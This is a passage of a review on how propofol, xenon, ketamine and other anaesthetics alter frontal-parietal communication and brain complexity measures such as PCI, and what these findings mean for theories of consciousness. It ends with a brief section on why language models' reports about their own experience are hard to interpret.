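It is also unclear where in the brain sensory signals are blocked. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia*, a plan for an fMRI study, starts from the idea that the block lies between the thalamus and the cortex, while the connections within the cortex that produce dreams keep working. In macaques on ketamine, however, touch signals still reached somatosensory cortex but did not travel from there to motor cortex. The site of the block may differ between drugs. A fall in frontal-to-parietal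 influence could then be a result of sensory disconnection, because a cortex that receives no information about the outside world has less to interpret. The EEG would look the same if the fall caused the disconnection.

The dose remains the hardest explanation to rule out. In Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues' volunteers, part of the fall in feedback outlasted the perceptual distortions, so weaker feedback does not always mean lost contact. People might lose contact only when feedback falls below some threshold, which would reconcile this with the results from unresponsive people. But a threshold is easy to propose after the fact, and nobody can yet say where it would lie because the low-dose studies used different measures from the surgical ones. Comparing people at a constant dose avoids the problem. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, volunteers at a constant level of propofol or dexmedetomidine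 were either responsive and connected or unresponsive and disconnected. The two states differed in the activity of the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri (part of parietal cortex), and the amount of drug alone could not explain the difference. The researchers call these regions fundamental for consciousness, but Sikka and colleagues point out that the study put dreamers and non-dreamers into one disconnected group. The scans also measured how active each region was, not the direction of influence between regions.

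## Experiments that stimulate the brain during anaesthesia

Most of the evidence on the direction of communication between frontal and parietal cortex comes from activity that researchers recorded but did not cause. In these recordings, frontal cortex can appear to drive parietal cortex if a hidden source drives both and reaches frontal cortex first. Stimulating frontal cortex at random moments avoids this problem. If only the hidden source drives parietal cortex, the stimulation won't affect parietal activity. If parietal activity does change after the stimulation, the effect must have come from frontal cortex, either directly or through other areas.

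The brain's own activity continues during stimulation, so researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings. Averaging over 150 pulses reduces activity unrelated to the pulse about twelvefold without shrinking the response to it. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) states that a pulse can test how far activity can spread and how stable it is, which spontaneous activity alone does not reveal.

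A response in parietal cortex after a frontal pulse shows that frontal cortex affected parietal cortex, but the signal may have travelled through the thalamus rather than directly. The magnetic coils used for stimulation also click and tap the scalp, so part of the response may come from hearing and touch.

### How the perturbational complexity index works

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a score for how widespread and varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. They calculated it in four steps:

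1. A coil over the scalp delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric current in the cortex beneath it. Sixty EEG electrodes record the response for the next 300 milliseconds.
2. A computer estimates which patches of cortex produced the averaged response. It then builds a table with a row for each patch and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
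3. A compression algorithm counts how many different patterns it needs to rebuild the table. For example, it can build the sequence 0101010101010101 from three pieces, but needs six for 0001101001000101.
4. The researchers divide this count by roughly the number of patterns that a random table would need if it had the same size and the same share of ones.

As a formula, this is:

PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

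Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is the uncertainty of a single entry, which depends only on the share of ones. If a table has 100,000 entries and 20% of them are ones, H is 0.72 bits. PCI is then 0.46 if the algorithm needs 2,000 patterns and 0.23 if it needs 1,000.

PCI is low when the table compresses well. This happens if the response stays near the coil, so that the ones cluster in a few rows, or if it spreads widely but every area does the same thing, so that the rows repeat one another. In one sleeping volunteer, Casali and colleagues used a weaker pulse to cause a brief local response and a stronger one to cause a slow wave across much of the cortex. PCI was just over 0.2 both times, compared with 0.51 when the volunteer was awake.

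The PCI calculation includes only activity that reliably follows the pulse, so muscle noise and common sources have little effect on the score. But PCI doesn't measure direction, so a response that spreads from frontal to parietal cortex can score the same as one that spreads the other way.

### What the index separates

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI from 208 recordings of 52 people. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in healthy, awake people, and from 0.12 to 0.31 in people who were in deep sleep or unresponsive on propofol, xenon or the sedative midazolam. Light sedation with propofol gave values in between, from 0.34 to 0.42. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a review by international experts, notes that PCI depends little on where the pulse lands.

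The 20 patients with brain injuries were a harder test. Two had locked-in syndrome, meaning they were aware but could communicate only with their eyes. These two scored 0.51 to 0.62, as high as healthy people. Six were in a vegetative state, in which patients are sometimes awake with their eyes open but show no sign of awareness. These six scored 0.19 to 0.31, in the same range as people under anaesthesia.

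For sleep and anaesthesia, however, the researchers assumed that the low-scoring people were unconscious. They considered volunteers anaesthetised if they did not react to mild shaking, which tests responsiveness. People woken from non-REM sleep often report dreams, although the researchers reduced this problem by recording early in the night. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and described a dream on waking, which suggests that PCI can stay high in someone cut off from their surroundings. Casali and colleagues recommended testing this further with ketamine.

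### Propofol, xenon and ketamine in 18 volunteers

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) ran that test in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*. They randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to the three drugs, six to each, and gave them enough that they stopped responding to any external stimulus. In each group, the researchers aimed the pulses at premotor cortex, part of the frontal lobe, in three volunteers and at parietal cortex in the other three. A few minutes after the volunteers recovered, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

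| Drug | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI unresponsive (range) | Response to the pulse | Reports on waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | Weak and local | No experiences |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | Strong and widespread, but uniform | No experiences |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | Widespread and varied | Long, vivid dreams in all six |

One volunteer on xenon had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking, but could recall no content. Four of the six on ketamine also hallucinated or saw the room distorted as they recovered. They could distinguish this from a long earlier phase in which their experience had nothing to do with the room. This makes it less likely that all the dreams arose during recovery, although nobody can match a dream to a particular pulse.

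Ketamine's high PCI score is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker feedback indicates a loss of experience. Sarasso and colleagues based their ketamine induction on the three-drug EEG study, giving the same 2 mg/kg over two minutes, and then continued with an infusion. At similar doses, the estimate of feedback fell by about a quarter in surgical patients, while the volunteers' response to a pulse stayed nearly as complex as when they were awake, and they later described dreams. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that connectivity between frontal and parietal cortex reflects contact with the surroundings or executive functions such as planning, and that PCI reflects the capacity for experience.

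The two measurements do not strictly contradict each other. PCI summarises a response across the whole cortex, so it could stay high if one pathway weakened moderately, and a fall of a quarter leaves most of the estimated feedback in place. To compare the directions, researchers would have to stimulate frontal cortex and measure the response in parietal cortex, then do the reverse. Sarasso and colleagues stimulated both areas but reported how complex the responses were, not how strongly each area affected the other. Three volunteers per site and drug would also be too few for a firm comparison.

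The same results give some support to the lost-feedback account for propofol. Under the drug, pulses to premotor cortex caused activity that stayed near the coil and faded. But the activity caused by pulses to parietal cortex also stayed local, which suggests that propofol blocks the spread of activity in general, not only feedback.

### Whether the score follows the drug or the experience

In this experiment, everyone on ketamine had a high PCI score and a dream, and everyone on propofol or xenon had neither. PCI could therefore reflect each drug's effect on the cortex rather than whether the person has an experience. Comparing people on the same drug would help separate these explanations. Some people dream on propofol, and if PCI follows experience, they should score higher than people who receive the same dose and report nothing.

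None of the six people on propofol reported dreaming, which is not surprising in such a small group. Two earlier studies found that 30% of volunteers report dreams on the drug. At that rate, about 12% of groups of six would include no one who reported a dream.

Forgetting could also explain some of the missing reports. Sarasso and colleagues consider it unlikely that all 12 volunteers given propofol or xenon forgot their dreams, partly because each had received a single anaesthetic. However, the xenon group had also received propofol. *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness* (Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues, 2019) reports that they were injected with 2 to 3 mg/kg so that the anaesthetist could insert a breathing device before starting the xenon. The team then waited until the calculated level of propofol was too low to cause anaesthesia, but that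 level may still have affected memory.

The ketamine result is more secure because it is based on reports of experience, not on their absence. All six volunteers had been completely unresponsive, yet all described experiences. The lowest ketamine score, 0.35, was also above the highest score that Casali and colleagues had found in sleep, anaesthesia or the vegetative state. But some ketamine scores were below the waking range, and a modest fall in the score could easily go undetected in a group of six.

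### Later analyses of the same recordings

Colombo and colleagues asked whether ordinary EEG, without any pulses, could separate the same states. EEG power falls as frequency rises, approximately as:

power ∝ frequency^β

The exponent β is the spectral slope. At −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and at −2, it cuts the power to a quarter. The researchers first removed peaks such as the alpha rhythm so that the slope described only the background activity.

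Between 1 and 40 Hz, the average slope of the power spectrum went from −1.01 in waking to −2.11 under propofol, and from −1.10 to −2.63 under xenon. At the propofol slope, power at 40 Hz is about 1/2,400 of power at 1 Hz, compared with about 1/40 in waking. Under ketamine, the slope changed only from −1.06 to −1.40, which was not statistically significant. The slope separated all ten recordings under propofol and xenon from the 20 recordings of people who were awake or on ketamine, and its correlation with PCI was 0.86.

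These results do not confirm Sarasso and colleagues' finding in new people, because the recordings came from 15 of the same 18 volunteers. The high correlation also adds little support, because the recordings form two well-separated groups. Any two measures that separate those groups will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated within each group.

Ketamine's nearly normal slope over the full range also reflects two opposite changes that partly cancelled out. Between 1 and 20 Hz, the average slope steepened from −0.82 to −1.40, although this change was not quite significant. Between 20 and 40 Hz, it became almost flat, going from −2.48 to −0.08, as expected from a drug that increases gamma activity. A slope near the waking value therefore does not mean that the EEG under ketamine is like the waking EEG.

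Casey and colleagues found better support for the slope in a separate experiment with dexmedetomidine, propofol and sleep, where a steeper slope accompanied reports of no experience. The comparison was between reports and did not depend on ketamine.

Readers can easily count the 2015 volunteers more than once. Chauhan and Khan present the slope and PCI results as two ways in which ketamine differs from other anaesthetics. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) also compares spontaneous EEG with PCI under xenon, propofol and ketamine. An analysis of those three drugs is independent support only if its recordings came from other people. The problem is common in this field. Sikka and colleagues found 16 experiments on dreaming under anaesthesia with 620 volunteers, but only ten separate groups and 356 people remained after they accounted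 for overlapping data.

### The same three drugs in rats

The perturbation study that covers all three drugs from the 2013 EEG paper was done in rats. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) implanted a stimulating electrode in the secondary motor cortex, near the front of the brain, and recorded from electrodes over most of the cortex. They gave a pulse of 50 microamperes every ten seconds, first while the rats were awake and then under anaesthesia. Most of the 12 rats received propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine on different days. The researchers raised each dose until the animal no longer reacted to a pinch of the tail. Unlike a magnetic stimulation coil, an implanted electrode does not click or tap the scalp, so the responses could not come from the rats hearing or feeling the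 device.

They used a newer version of PCI. The computer reduces the response to a few components, each a pattern of voltage across the electrodes, and counts how often each component moves from one state to another beyond what it does before the pulse. The score is:

PCIˢᵀ = number of components × average number of state transitions

Four components with ten transitions each give a score of 40, so these values cannot be compared with the human ones. In the table, "lasting response" is how long the EEG kept the same timing from pulse to pulse. "Linked pairs" is the average share of other electrodes with which an electrode had a significant functional connection 180 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

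| Drug | Rats | PCIˢᵀ, awake → anaesthetised | Lasting response (seconds) | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 9 | 42.4 → 6.6 | 0.32 → 0.13 | 62% → 16% |
| Sevoflurane | 10 | 32.5 → 8.6 | 0.27 → 0.12 | 60% → 27% |
| Ketamine | 8 | 41.8 → 21.1 | 0.32 → 0.23 (not significant) | 69% → 59% (not significant) |

Propofol and sevoflurane had similar effects, which fits their shared action on GABA receptors. Ketamine halved the score but left it well above the scores under the other two drugs. It reduced the number of state transitions in each component but did not significantly reduce the number of components, so the response still differed between areas.

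Arena and colleagues also found a likely reason for the collapse. About 80 milliseconds after the pulse, fast activity (20 to 40 Hz) dropped below its usual level, which suggests that neurons briefly fell silent. Under propofol and sevoflurane, the response lost its consistent timing soon afterwards. Fast activity later returned at only 33% of electrodes under propofol and 45% under sevoflurane, and it was no longer timed to the pulse. The silence also occurred under ketamine, but fast activity returned at 90% of electrodes. Under propofol, stronger pulses deepened and prolonged the silence and did not overcome the drug's effect.

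Stimulating frontal cortex gives causal evidence about its influence on other areas. In awake rats, a frontal pulse had a lasting effect across the cortex. Propofol and sevoflurane shortened this effect, but much of it remained under ketamine. If all three drugs shared a loss of frontal influence, ketamine should have acted more like the other two. However, the experiments did not stimulate parietal cortex, so they could not test whether feedback weakened more than feedforward influence. The connections in the table are also undirected.

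Complexity fell much more in the rats under ketamine than in Sarasso and colleagues' volunteers, and depth of anaesthesia may explain part of the difference. Arena, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity*, compared a dose just high enough to make rats unresponsive with twice that dose. At the lower dose, complexity fell only slightly, and activity became slower in frontal areas but not in posterior ones. At the higher dose, complexity fell considerably and activity became slower in posteromedial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain.

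These experiments show that ketamine preserves complexity only up to a certain depth of anaesthesia. They cannot show whether experience ends, or at what dose, because rats can't report dreams.

### Waking rats through prefrontal cortex

Researchers can also test a proposed signature by waking an animal while the anaesthetic is still in its brain. The signature should disappear when the animal wakes if it marks the loss of wakefulness, but remain if it marks the presence of the drug.

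In 2018, Dinesh Pal, George Mashour and colleagues delivered carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, into the prefrontal cortex of rats that were continuously breathing sevoflurane. The rats showed wake-like behaviour despite the anaesthetic. Carbachol in parietal cortex did not wake them. Noradrenaline in either region made the EEG look more active, but the rats stayed anaesthetised.

In 2020 the team analysed the EEG from these experiments. Sevoflurane had weakened functional connectivity between cortical areas at 85 to 155 Hz, and this connectivity did not recover when carbachol in prefrontal cortex woke the rats. Its loss therefore depended on the drug rather than on whether the rats were awake. The complexity of the spontaneous EEG rose in the rats that woke, but it rose similarly in rats that had received one of the other treatments and stayed anaesthetised, so an increase in complexity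 did not show that a rat was awake.

This seriously weakens any claim that an EEG change during anaesthesia must reflect the animal's state. It does not directly refute the 2013 proposal, because the researchers measured undirected connectivity at frequencies far above those in the human studies. They also measured the complexity of spontaneous activity, whereas PCI depends on the response to a pulse. Spontaneous complexity could rise because local activity becomes more irregular, even if the areas do not affect one another.

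The experiments also don't show that prefrontal cortex wakes the animal by influencing parietal cortex. Prefrontal cortex also connects to the arousal centres of the brainstem and hypothalamus, so carbachol could have acted through those centres, with parietal cortex playing no special part.

### Waking macaques through the thalamus

Three teams have aroused anaesthetised macaques by stimulating the central thalamus, a group of nuclei with widespread connections to the cortex. The animals kept receiving the anaesthetic throughout the stimulation. Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020) used isoflurane or propofol, while Bastos and colleagues (2021) and Tasserie and colleagues (2022) used propofol.

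| Study | Site | Stimulation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redinbaugh and colleagues | Central lateral nucleus | 50 Hz, a fraction of a milliampere per contact | Eyes opened, face and limbs moved, reactions to touch increased |
| Bastos and colleagues | Central thalamus | 180 Hz, up to a few milliamperes | Eyes opened, animals moved |
| Tasserie and colleagues | Central thalamus | About 130 Hz, set at 3 or 5 volts | Eyes opened, animals moved, with more arousal at 5 volts |

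The effect of stimulation depended on its site. Tasserie and colleagues also stimulated the ventrolateral thalamus, which belongs to the motor system, and the animals did not wake. Stimulating just any nearby tissue would therefore probably not have woken them. Redinbaugh and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the frequency of stimulation.

Cortical activity changed along with behaviour. Stimulation reversed the slow waves and other changes that propofol had caused in Bastos and colleagues' macaques. Redinbaugh and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field and the lateral intraparietal area, the two areas where Ma and colleagues had found stronger coupling under propofol. They found that anaesthesia weakened feedback to the upper layers of the cortex, and that stimulation brought back activity more like that of waking. Luppi and colleagues analysed scans with thalamic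 stimulation and found that integrated information also recovered.

These results show that stimulating the central thalamus can raise arousal and change cortical activity, but not that restored feedback caused the arousal. The thalamus sends signals to both frontal and parietal cortex, so it could restore communication between them and wake the animal by separate routes. To find out whether feedback is necessary, researchers would have to stimulate the thalamus while blocking the fibres from frontal to parietal cortex.

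Ketamine may also need a different explanation. Kordas describes a randomised study of 160 healthy men that measured how much energy the thalamus used. Under propofol, sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine, energy use differed between men who were aware of their surroundings and men who were not, but under S-ketamine there was no such difference. None of the three macaque studies tested whether thalamic stimulation can wake an animal whose main anaesthetic is ketamine.

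### Whether an aroused animal has experiences

Eye opening and movement are evidence of arousal, but only weak evidence of experience. Patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes, yet the six whom Casali and colleagues tested had PCI scores as low as those of anaesthetised people. Experience can also occur without a response. Sarasso and colleagues' volunteers on ketamine did not respond to any stimulus but had vivid dreams.

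Some of the macaques' behaviour was more complex than eye opening, but reactions to touch can be reflexes. The strongest evidence that stimulation restored more than arousal comes from Tasserie and colleagues, who played sequences of sounds that occasionally broke a pattern. Propofol disrupted the brain's response to these violations, and stimulating the central thalamus restored a widespread response. This shows that the cortex was again processing relations between sounds over time. It is less certain that the animals heard the sounds consciously. Casali and colleagues note that late brain responses to unexpected sounds can be present in unconscious people and absent in conscious people.

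A voluntary response would be more convincing. Researchers could train a macaque to choose between two buttons according to what it hears, then test whether it still chooses correctly when stimulation wakes it from propofol. Success would be evidence of connected consciousness, like a patient squeezing a hand on command. Failure would be harder to interpret, because propofol could still impair the animal's memory, attention or movement.

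PCI could provide a second test that doesn't require the animal to respond. Researchers could rouse an animal by stimulating its thalamus, pause the stimulation briefly, and send a pulse to the cortex before the animal becomes unresponsive again. A cortical response of low complexity in an animal with open eyes would resemble the pattern in vegetative patients. High complexity would suggest that more than arousal had returned, although PCI has been compared with reports of experience only in people.

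## What the findings mean for theories of consciousness

Theories of consciousness try to identify the brain process that produces experience. Anaesthetics offer only an indirect test of these theories. Researchers can use them to take experience away and see which processes stop, but each drug changes many processes at once, and a process that stops along with experience may not have produced it.

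### Correlates, necessary conditions and sufficient conditions

Weaker feedback under the three drugs is at most a correlate of consciousness in the ordinary sense, meaning something that changes when consciousness changes. A correlate need not be a necessary condition, without which there is no experience, or a sufficient condition, which guarantees some experience. Smoke, for example, is a good correlate of fire but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, while oxygen is necessary but not sufficient. Researchers also use "neural correlate of consciousness" in a stricter sense, which *Hypnotic Induction of Deafness to Elementary Sounds* defines as the minimal neural mechanisms of a specific experience.

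The terms swap when the question is about loss. If losing feedback is sufficient to end experience, then feedback is necessary for experience.

Drug studies can more easily refute than establish claims that feedback from frontal to parietal cortex is necessary or sufficient for experience. One person who dreamed without any such feedback would show that it is not necessary, and one person who had normal feedback but no experience would show that it is not sufficient. Neither case has been clearly demonstrated yet. Under ketamine, estimated feedback fell by only about a quarter, so enough may have remained to support experience. In Nicolaou and colleagues' patients, estimated feedback rose under anaesthesia, but muscle noise could explain the rise, and unresponsive patients may still have had experiences.

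To show that feedback is necessary for consciousness, researchers would have to remove it and leave everything else alone. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes a mouse experiment that came close. Researchers silenced the feedback from secondary motor cortex to somatosensory cortex with light, which is more selective than any anaesthetic, and the mice stopped detecting touches. To show that feedback is sufficient, researchers would have to restore it alone in an anaesthetised person and find that experience returned.

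### Theories with a central role for frontal cortex

*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 public debate between proponents of rival theories, in which Stanislas Dehaene spoke for global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons with long fibres amplifies and broadcasts it, so that the person can name it, remember it and act on it. The network "ignites" suddenly, typically 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, and feedback then sustains the activity. Prefrontal and parietal areas form the network's hub, although Dehaene says people often mistakenly equate the theory with claims about prefrontal cortex.

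The theory predicts that all three drugs should weaken long-range communication, especially feedback. Mashour and colleagues give a molecular reason to expect this from ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors. Later feedback depends more on these receptors, whereas the first sweep of activity forward through the cortex relies mainly on AMPA receptors. They argue that general anaesthesia works mainly by disrupting access, meaning the availability of information to memory, speech and action.

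Dreams under ketamine are the hardest result for this theory to explain. Its proponents accept that the network can ignite without a stimulus, so a dream could occupy a workspace that no longer receives sensory input. But the workspace would then still be working, and weaker frontal-to-parietal feedback would not show that it had failed. Mashour and colleagues nevertheless cite the macaque scans as evidence that ketamine suppresses the workspace much as propofol and sevoflurane do. If they are right, people anaesthetised with ketamine as deeply as the macaques were should not have vivid dreams.

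Stephen Fleming presented higher-order theories. According to these theories, the brain can represent a red apple well enough to guide a hand towards it without the person experiencing the apple, because experience requires a second, higher-order representation that monitors the first. In some versions the second representation only tracks how reliable the first is, and in others it contains everything the person experiences. Fleming links this monitoring to prefrontal and parietal cortex.

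Higher-order theories therefore predict that an anaesthetic will end experience if it stops this monitoring. They do not clearly predict a selective loss of feedback, because frontal areas need feedforward signals from sensory areas in order to monitor them. In the surgical patients on ketamine, feedforward influence did not fall significantly. Some versions may require feedback as well, since Fleming allows that the two representations may have to exchange signals repeatedly. All versions imply that someone dreaming on ketamine still has higher-order representations, but none of the three-drug studies measured these. Studies of anaesthesia have so far tested higher-order theories only weakly.

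### Theories centred on sensory and posterior cortex

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places the start of experience earlier. For about 100 milliseconds after an image appears, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which pick out colours, movement and even faces. Lamme argues that this sweep is unconscious however far it travels, and that experience begins when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, joining the separate features into one scene. Frontal cortex becomes involved when the person attends to the scene, stores it in memory or reports it.

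On this view, a drug that ends experience must disrupt feedback within sensory cortex, whatever it does between frontal and parietal areas. Lamme cites recordings from anaesthetised animals, in which visual neurons still respond to features but the effects of feedback disappear. The view also fits Gómez and colleagues' finding that propofol weakened connections in both directions between two auditory areas. Ketamine is harder to explain. Lamme suggests that recurrent processing may selectively activate NMDA receptors, which ketamine blocks. If the processing depends on these receptors, ketamine should prevent experience, not just disconnect people from their surroundings. Enough local feedback might survive a partial block to support a dream, but that would have to be measured. Little of the existing evidence helps. In a database that Mudrik and colleagues consulted, 97% of the experiments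 on this theory concern what people perceive, and very few compare states such as waking and anaesthesia.

Of the experiments testing integrated information theory, 81% have studied such states. Its proponents start from properties that every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and look for a physical system with matching causal properties. According to the theory, consciousness belongs to the set of neurons that affect one another most strongly as a whole, beyond what their separate parts do. These neurons do not all have to be active, but they must be ready to affect one another. Proponents expect to find this set mainly in posterior cortex, where many neurons form dense grids. Melanie Boly presented the theory, although she also led the Liège modelling study in which propofol weakened the frontal-to-parietal connection.

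Integrated information theory predicts that propofol and sevoflurane break up causal interactions in posterior cortex, and that ketamine leaves them largely intact in people who dream. Under this theory, weaker influence from frontal cortex matters much less. The brain's response to a magnetic pulse stays complex under ketamine, as the theory predicts, and Boly counts ketamine anaesthesia as a state in which people are conscious but unresponsive. However, this support is indirect. Boly describes the perturbational complexity index as only a crude stand-in for integrated information, which nobody can calculate exactly for a whole brain, and Mudrik and colleagues point out that the results also fit workspace theory.

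Luppi and colleagues found that their measure of integrated information fell in macaques on ketamine. Of the anaesthetic results, this is the hardest to reconcile with integrated information theory. It is not decisive, because their measure differs from the quantity the theory defines and the animals may have been too deeply anaesthetised to dream.

### A theory about single neurons

According to dendritic integration theory, consciousness depends on layer 5 pyramidal neurons combining sensory signals with feedback from higher areas. *The Consciousness of Pain* lists the disruption of feedback at these cells' upper dendrites as one of two main hypotheses about how anaesthetics interfere with consciousness. If the theory is right, a drug that ends experience should uncouple these dendrites from the cell body, while a drug that permits dreams should leave them coupled.

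The mouse experiments found uncoupling under three anaesthetics, one of which was ketamine mixed with xylazine. If ketamine alone uncouples the cells at doses where people dream, that would be strong evidence against the theory. There is some reason to expect that it doesn't, because the coupling depends on the thalamus, which ketamine does not depress, and on the brain's arousal systems. According to Mashour and Hudetz, ketamine raises acetylcholine, one of the arousal chemicals, in the cortex. Repeating the experiment with ketamine alone would be a clear test.

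Propofol remains untested too. Its action on GABA receptors may not explain all of its effects, because *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* lists a type of calcium channel among its other targets. Dendrites use calcium channels to carry strong signals towards the cell body, so propofol might act on dendrites directly.

### Why dreams separate the theories better than lost feedback

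Each of these theories requires some parts of the cortex to keep influencing others, and an anaesthetic weakens many of these influences at once. A person who has no experience on propofol has probably lost long-range broadcasting, feedback within sensory areas and the capacity for complex responses, so supporters of each theory can explain the lack of experience by the loss their theory emphasises. Mashour and colleagues accept that the effects of anaesthetics are "broadly consistent with all four" of the theories they compare (those above except dendritic integration theory). *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* likewise describes workspace theory and integrated information theory as converging on a loss of large-scale integration.

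A finding that several theories predict equally well does not favour any of them over the others. Suppose two theories each give weaker feedback under propofol a 90% probability. Observing weaker feedback then leaves the odds between them unchanged. But if one theory gives vivid dreams under ketamine an 80% probability and the other gives them 20%, confirming such a dream multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by four.

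Ketamine is informative because it often cuts off contact with the surroundings without ending experience, whereas propofol more often seems to end both. Mashour wrote in *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* (2014) that the two drugs probably induce quite different states, but that they share a functional outcome, which is that the patient no longer responds.

### Experience, access or arousal

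Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the availability of its contents for reasoning, memory and report. Lamme and Boly hold that posterior cortex can support experience and that frontal cortex contributes to what people do with it. Workspace theorists doubt that any experience remains when access is lost.

When people concentrating on a task fail to notice an object in plain view, Lamme says that they experienced it but could not report it, whereas Dehaene and Fleming say that they did not experience it. An experiment cannot settle the dispute as long as the two sides disagree about what its participants were conscious of.

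Frontal cortex might also support arousal. Carbachol in prefrontal cortex made rats on sevoflurane behave as if awake, and Mashour and colleagues take this as evidence that the region helps to control the level of consciousness. But a region can help to bring about the state in which experience is possible without supporting any particular experience, so those who think consciousness depends on posterior cortex can accept the result. They can also note that limited frontal damage does not usually abolish consciousness. Mashour and colleagues reply that the workspace is spread over many areas, so only severe damage on both sides should abolish it.

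Sleep findings offer some support both to theories that place consciousness in posterior cortex and to those that give frontal cortex a role. In both REM and non-REM sleep, dreaming coincided with less slow activity in posterior cortex. In REM sleep, it also coincided with faster activity in frontal cortex. This frontal activity cannot be a by-product of reporting, because the sleepers described their dreams only after waking.

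Mashour and Hudetz tried to reconcile the evidence by separating the level of consciousness, roughly how awake a person is, from its content, what the person experiences. In their scheme, drugs lower the level by acting on the brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus, and degrade the content by disrupting communication within the cortex and between cortex and thalamus. Dexmedetomidine mainly affects level and ketamine mainly affects content, while propofol and sevoflurane affect both. Frontal-parietal disconnection would therefore affect content. It need not be a side effect of the drugs' action on sleep circuits, because ketamine also weakened connectivity in slices of cortex with no thalamus attached.

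The view that ketamine removes the content of consciousness but not its level fits patients who look awake but take in nothing of the room. It explains their long, vivid dreams less well. Those dreams have plenty of content, so ketamine seems to cut content off from the surroundings more than it removes it. Many volunteers given dexmedetomidine, which supposedly lowers the level of consciousness, also report dreams. Mashour and Hudetz concede that level and content are interdependent and that two dimensions may be too few.

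They also mention that connections within the cortex return only to a limited extent when people first recover from anaesthesia, and infer that experience is probably impoverished at that point. However, if people can already respond, even connected consciousness does not require fully restored connectivity.

### The Cogitate test

The largest direct comparison of workspace theory and integrated information theory used people who were awake. Before the Cogitate consortium ran this test, proponents of each theory agreed on predictions and on what would count as failure. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 256 people with fMRI, MEG or electrodes inside the skull. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to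 1.5 seconds.

A computer program could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using recordings from posterior cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using recordings from prefrontal cortex. It could also identify which way a face was turned from the posterior recordings, with about 95% accuracy (chance was 33%), but not from the prefrontal ones, even though the participants plainly saw which way the faces were turned. Adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones never improved accuracy.

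Workspace theory also predicted that prefrontal cortex would ignite again when the picture disappeared, because the person's experience changes at that moment. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded responses at both the start and end of the picture, although some electrodes in visual areas did. This is a problem for the idea that frontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences. Ferrante and colleagues write that the results also challenge higher-order theories in which prefrontal cortex supplies the content of an experience, but not those in which it only makes content held elsewhere conscious.

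Integrated information theory did no better on its central prediction. Its proponents expected visual areas to stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. They could have missed sustained synchrony because they had just 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. They similarly reply that each electrode recording from frontal cortex sums the activity of many neurons, which could hide a fine-grained code. Dehaene points to monkey experiments in which researchers identified individual pictures from the firing of prefrontal neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice,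 where such recordings are easier to make.

A process that is missing while a person sees something cannot be necessary for seeing it, provided the recording would have detected that process. The Cogitate test can therefore help show whether a process is necessary, which most anaesthetic studies do not. But everyone in it was conscious throughout, so it could not show what has to fail for experience to stop. Its measures of connectivity also did not show which way signals travelled between areas. Frontal feedback might carry little detail about a face and still be needed to keep the rest of the cortex in a state that supports experience.

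Dreams under ketamine count against that possibility if feedback is low while they occur, but they cannot show that experience occurs without access. A person who describes a dream after waking must have stored some of it in memory, so at least part of the dream was available outside sensory cortex. Nobody could report an experience that was never accessible, and Mashour and colleagues observe that there is no method for producing such an experience.

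## Whether the findings can be used to judge machines

Anaesthesia studies compare the same brain in different states. A volunteer has the same neurons and nerve fibres before, during and after a dose of propofol, so a change in her recordings cannot come from a difference in anatomy. She can also describe her experience before the drug and after it wears off. She may forget a dream she had under the drug, but researchers have good reason to take her reports seriously, because they have experiences themselves and can describe them.

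A researcher could copy half of this design with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. She could disable one part of the model, record what changes, restore the part exactly and repeat the test thousands of times, which no anaesthetist can do with a patient. The other half of the design relies on patients' reports, which are much harder to replace.

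### Why a model's reports do not fill the gap

Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, dreams and waking up, so a language model trained on it can describe experience fluently whether or not it has any. Companies also make their models answer that they are not conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* argues that these two influences determine what a model says about its own consciousness, so neither a claim nor a denial is believable.

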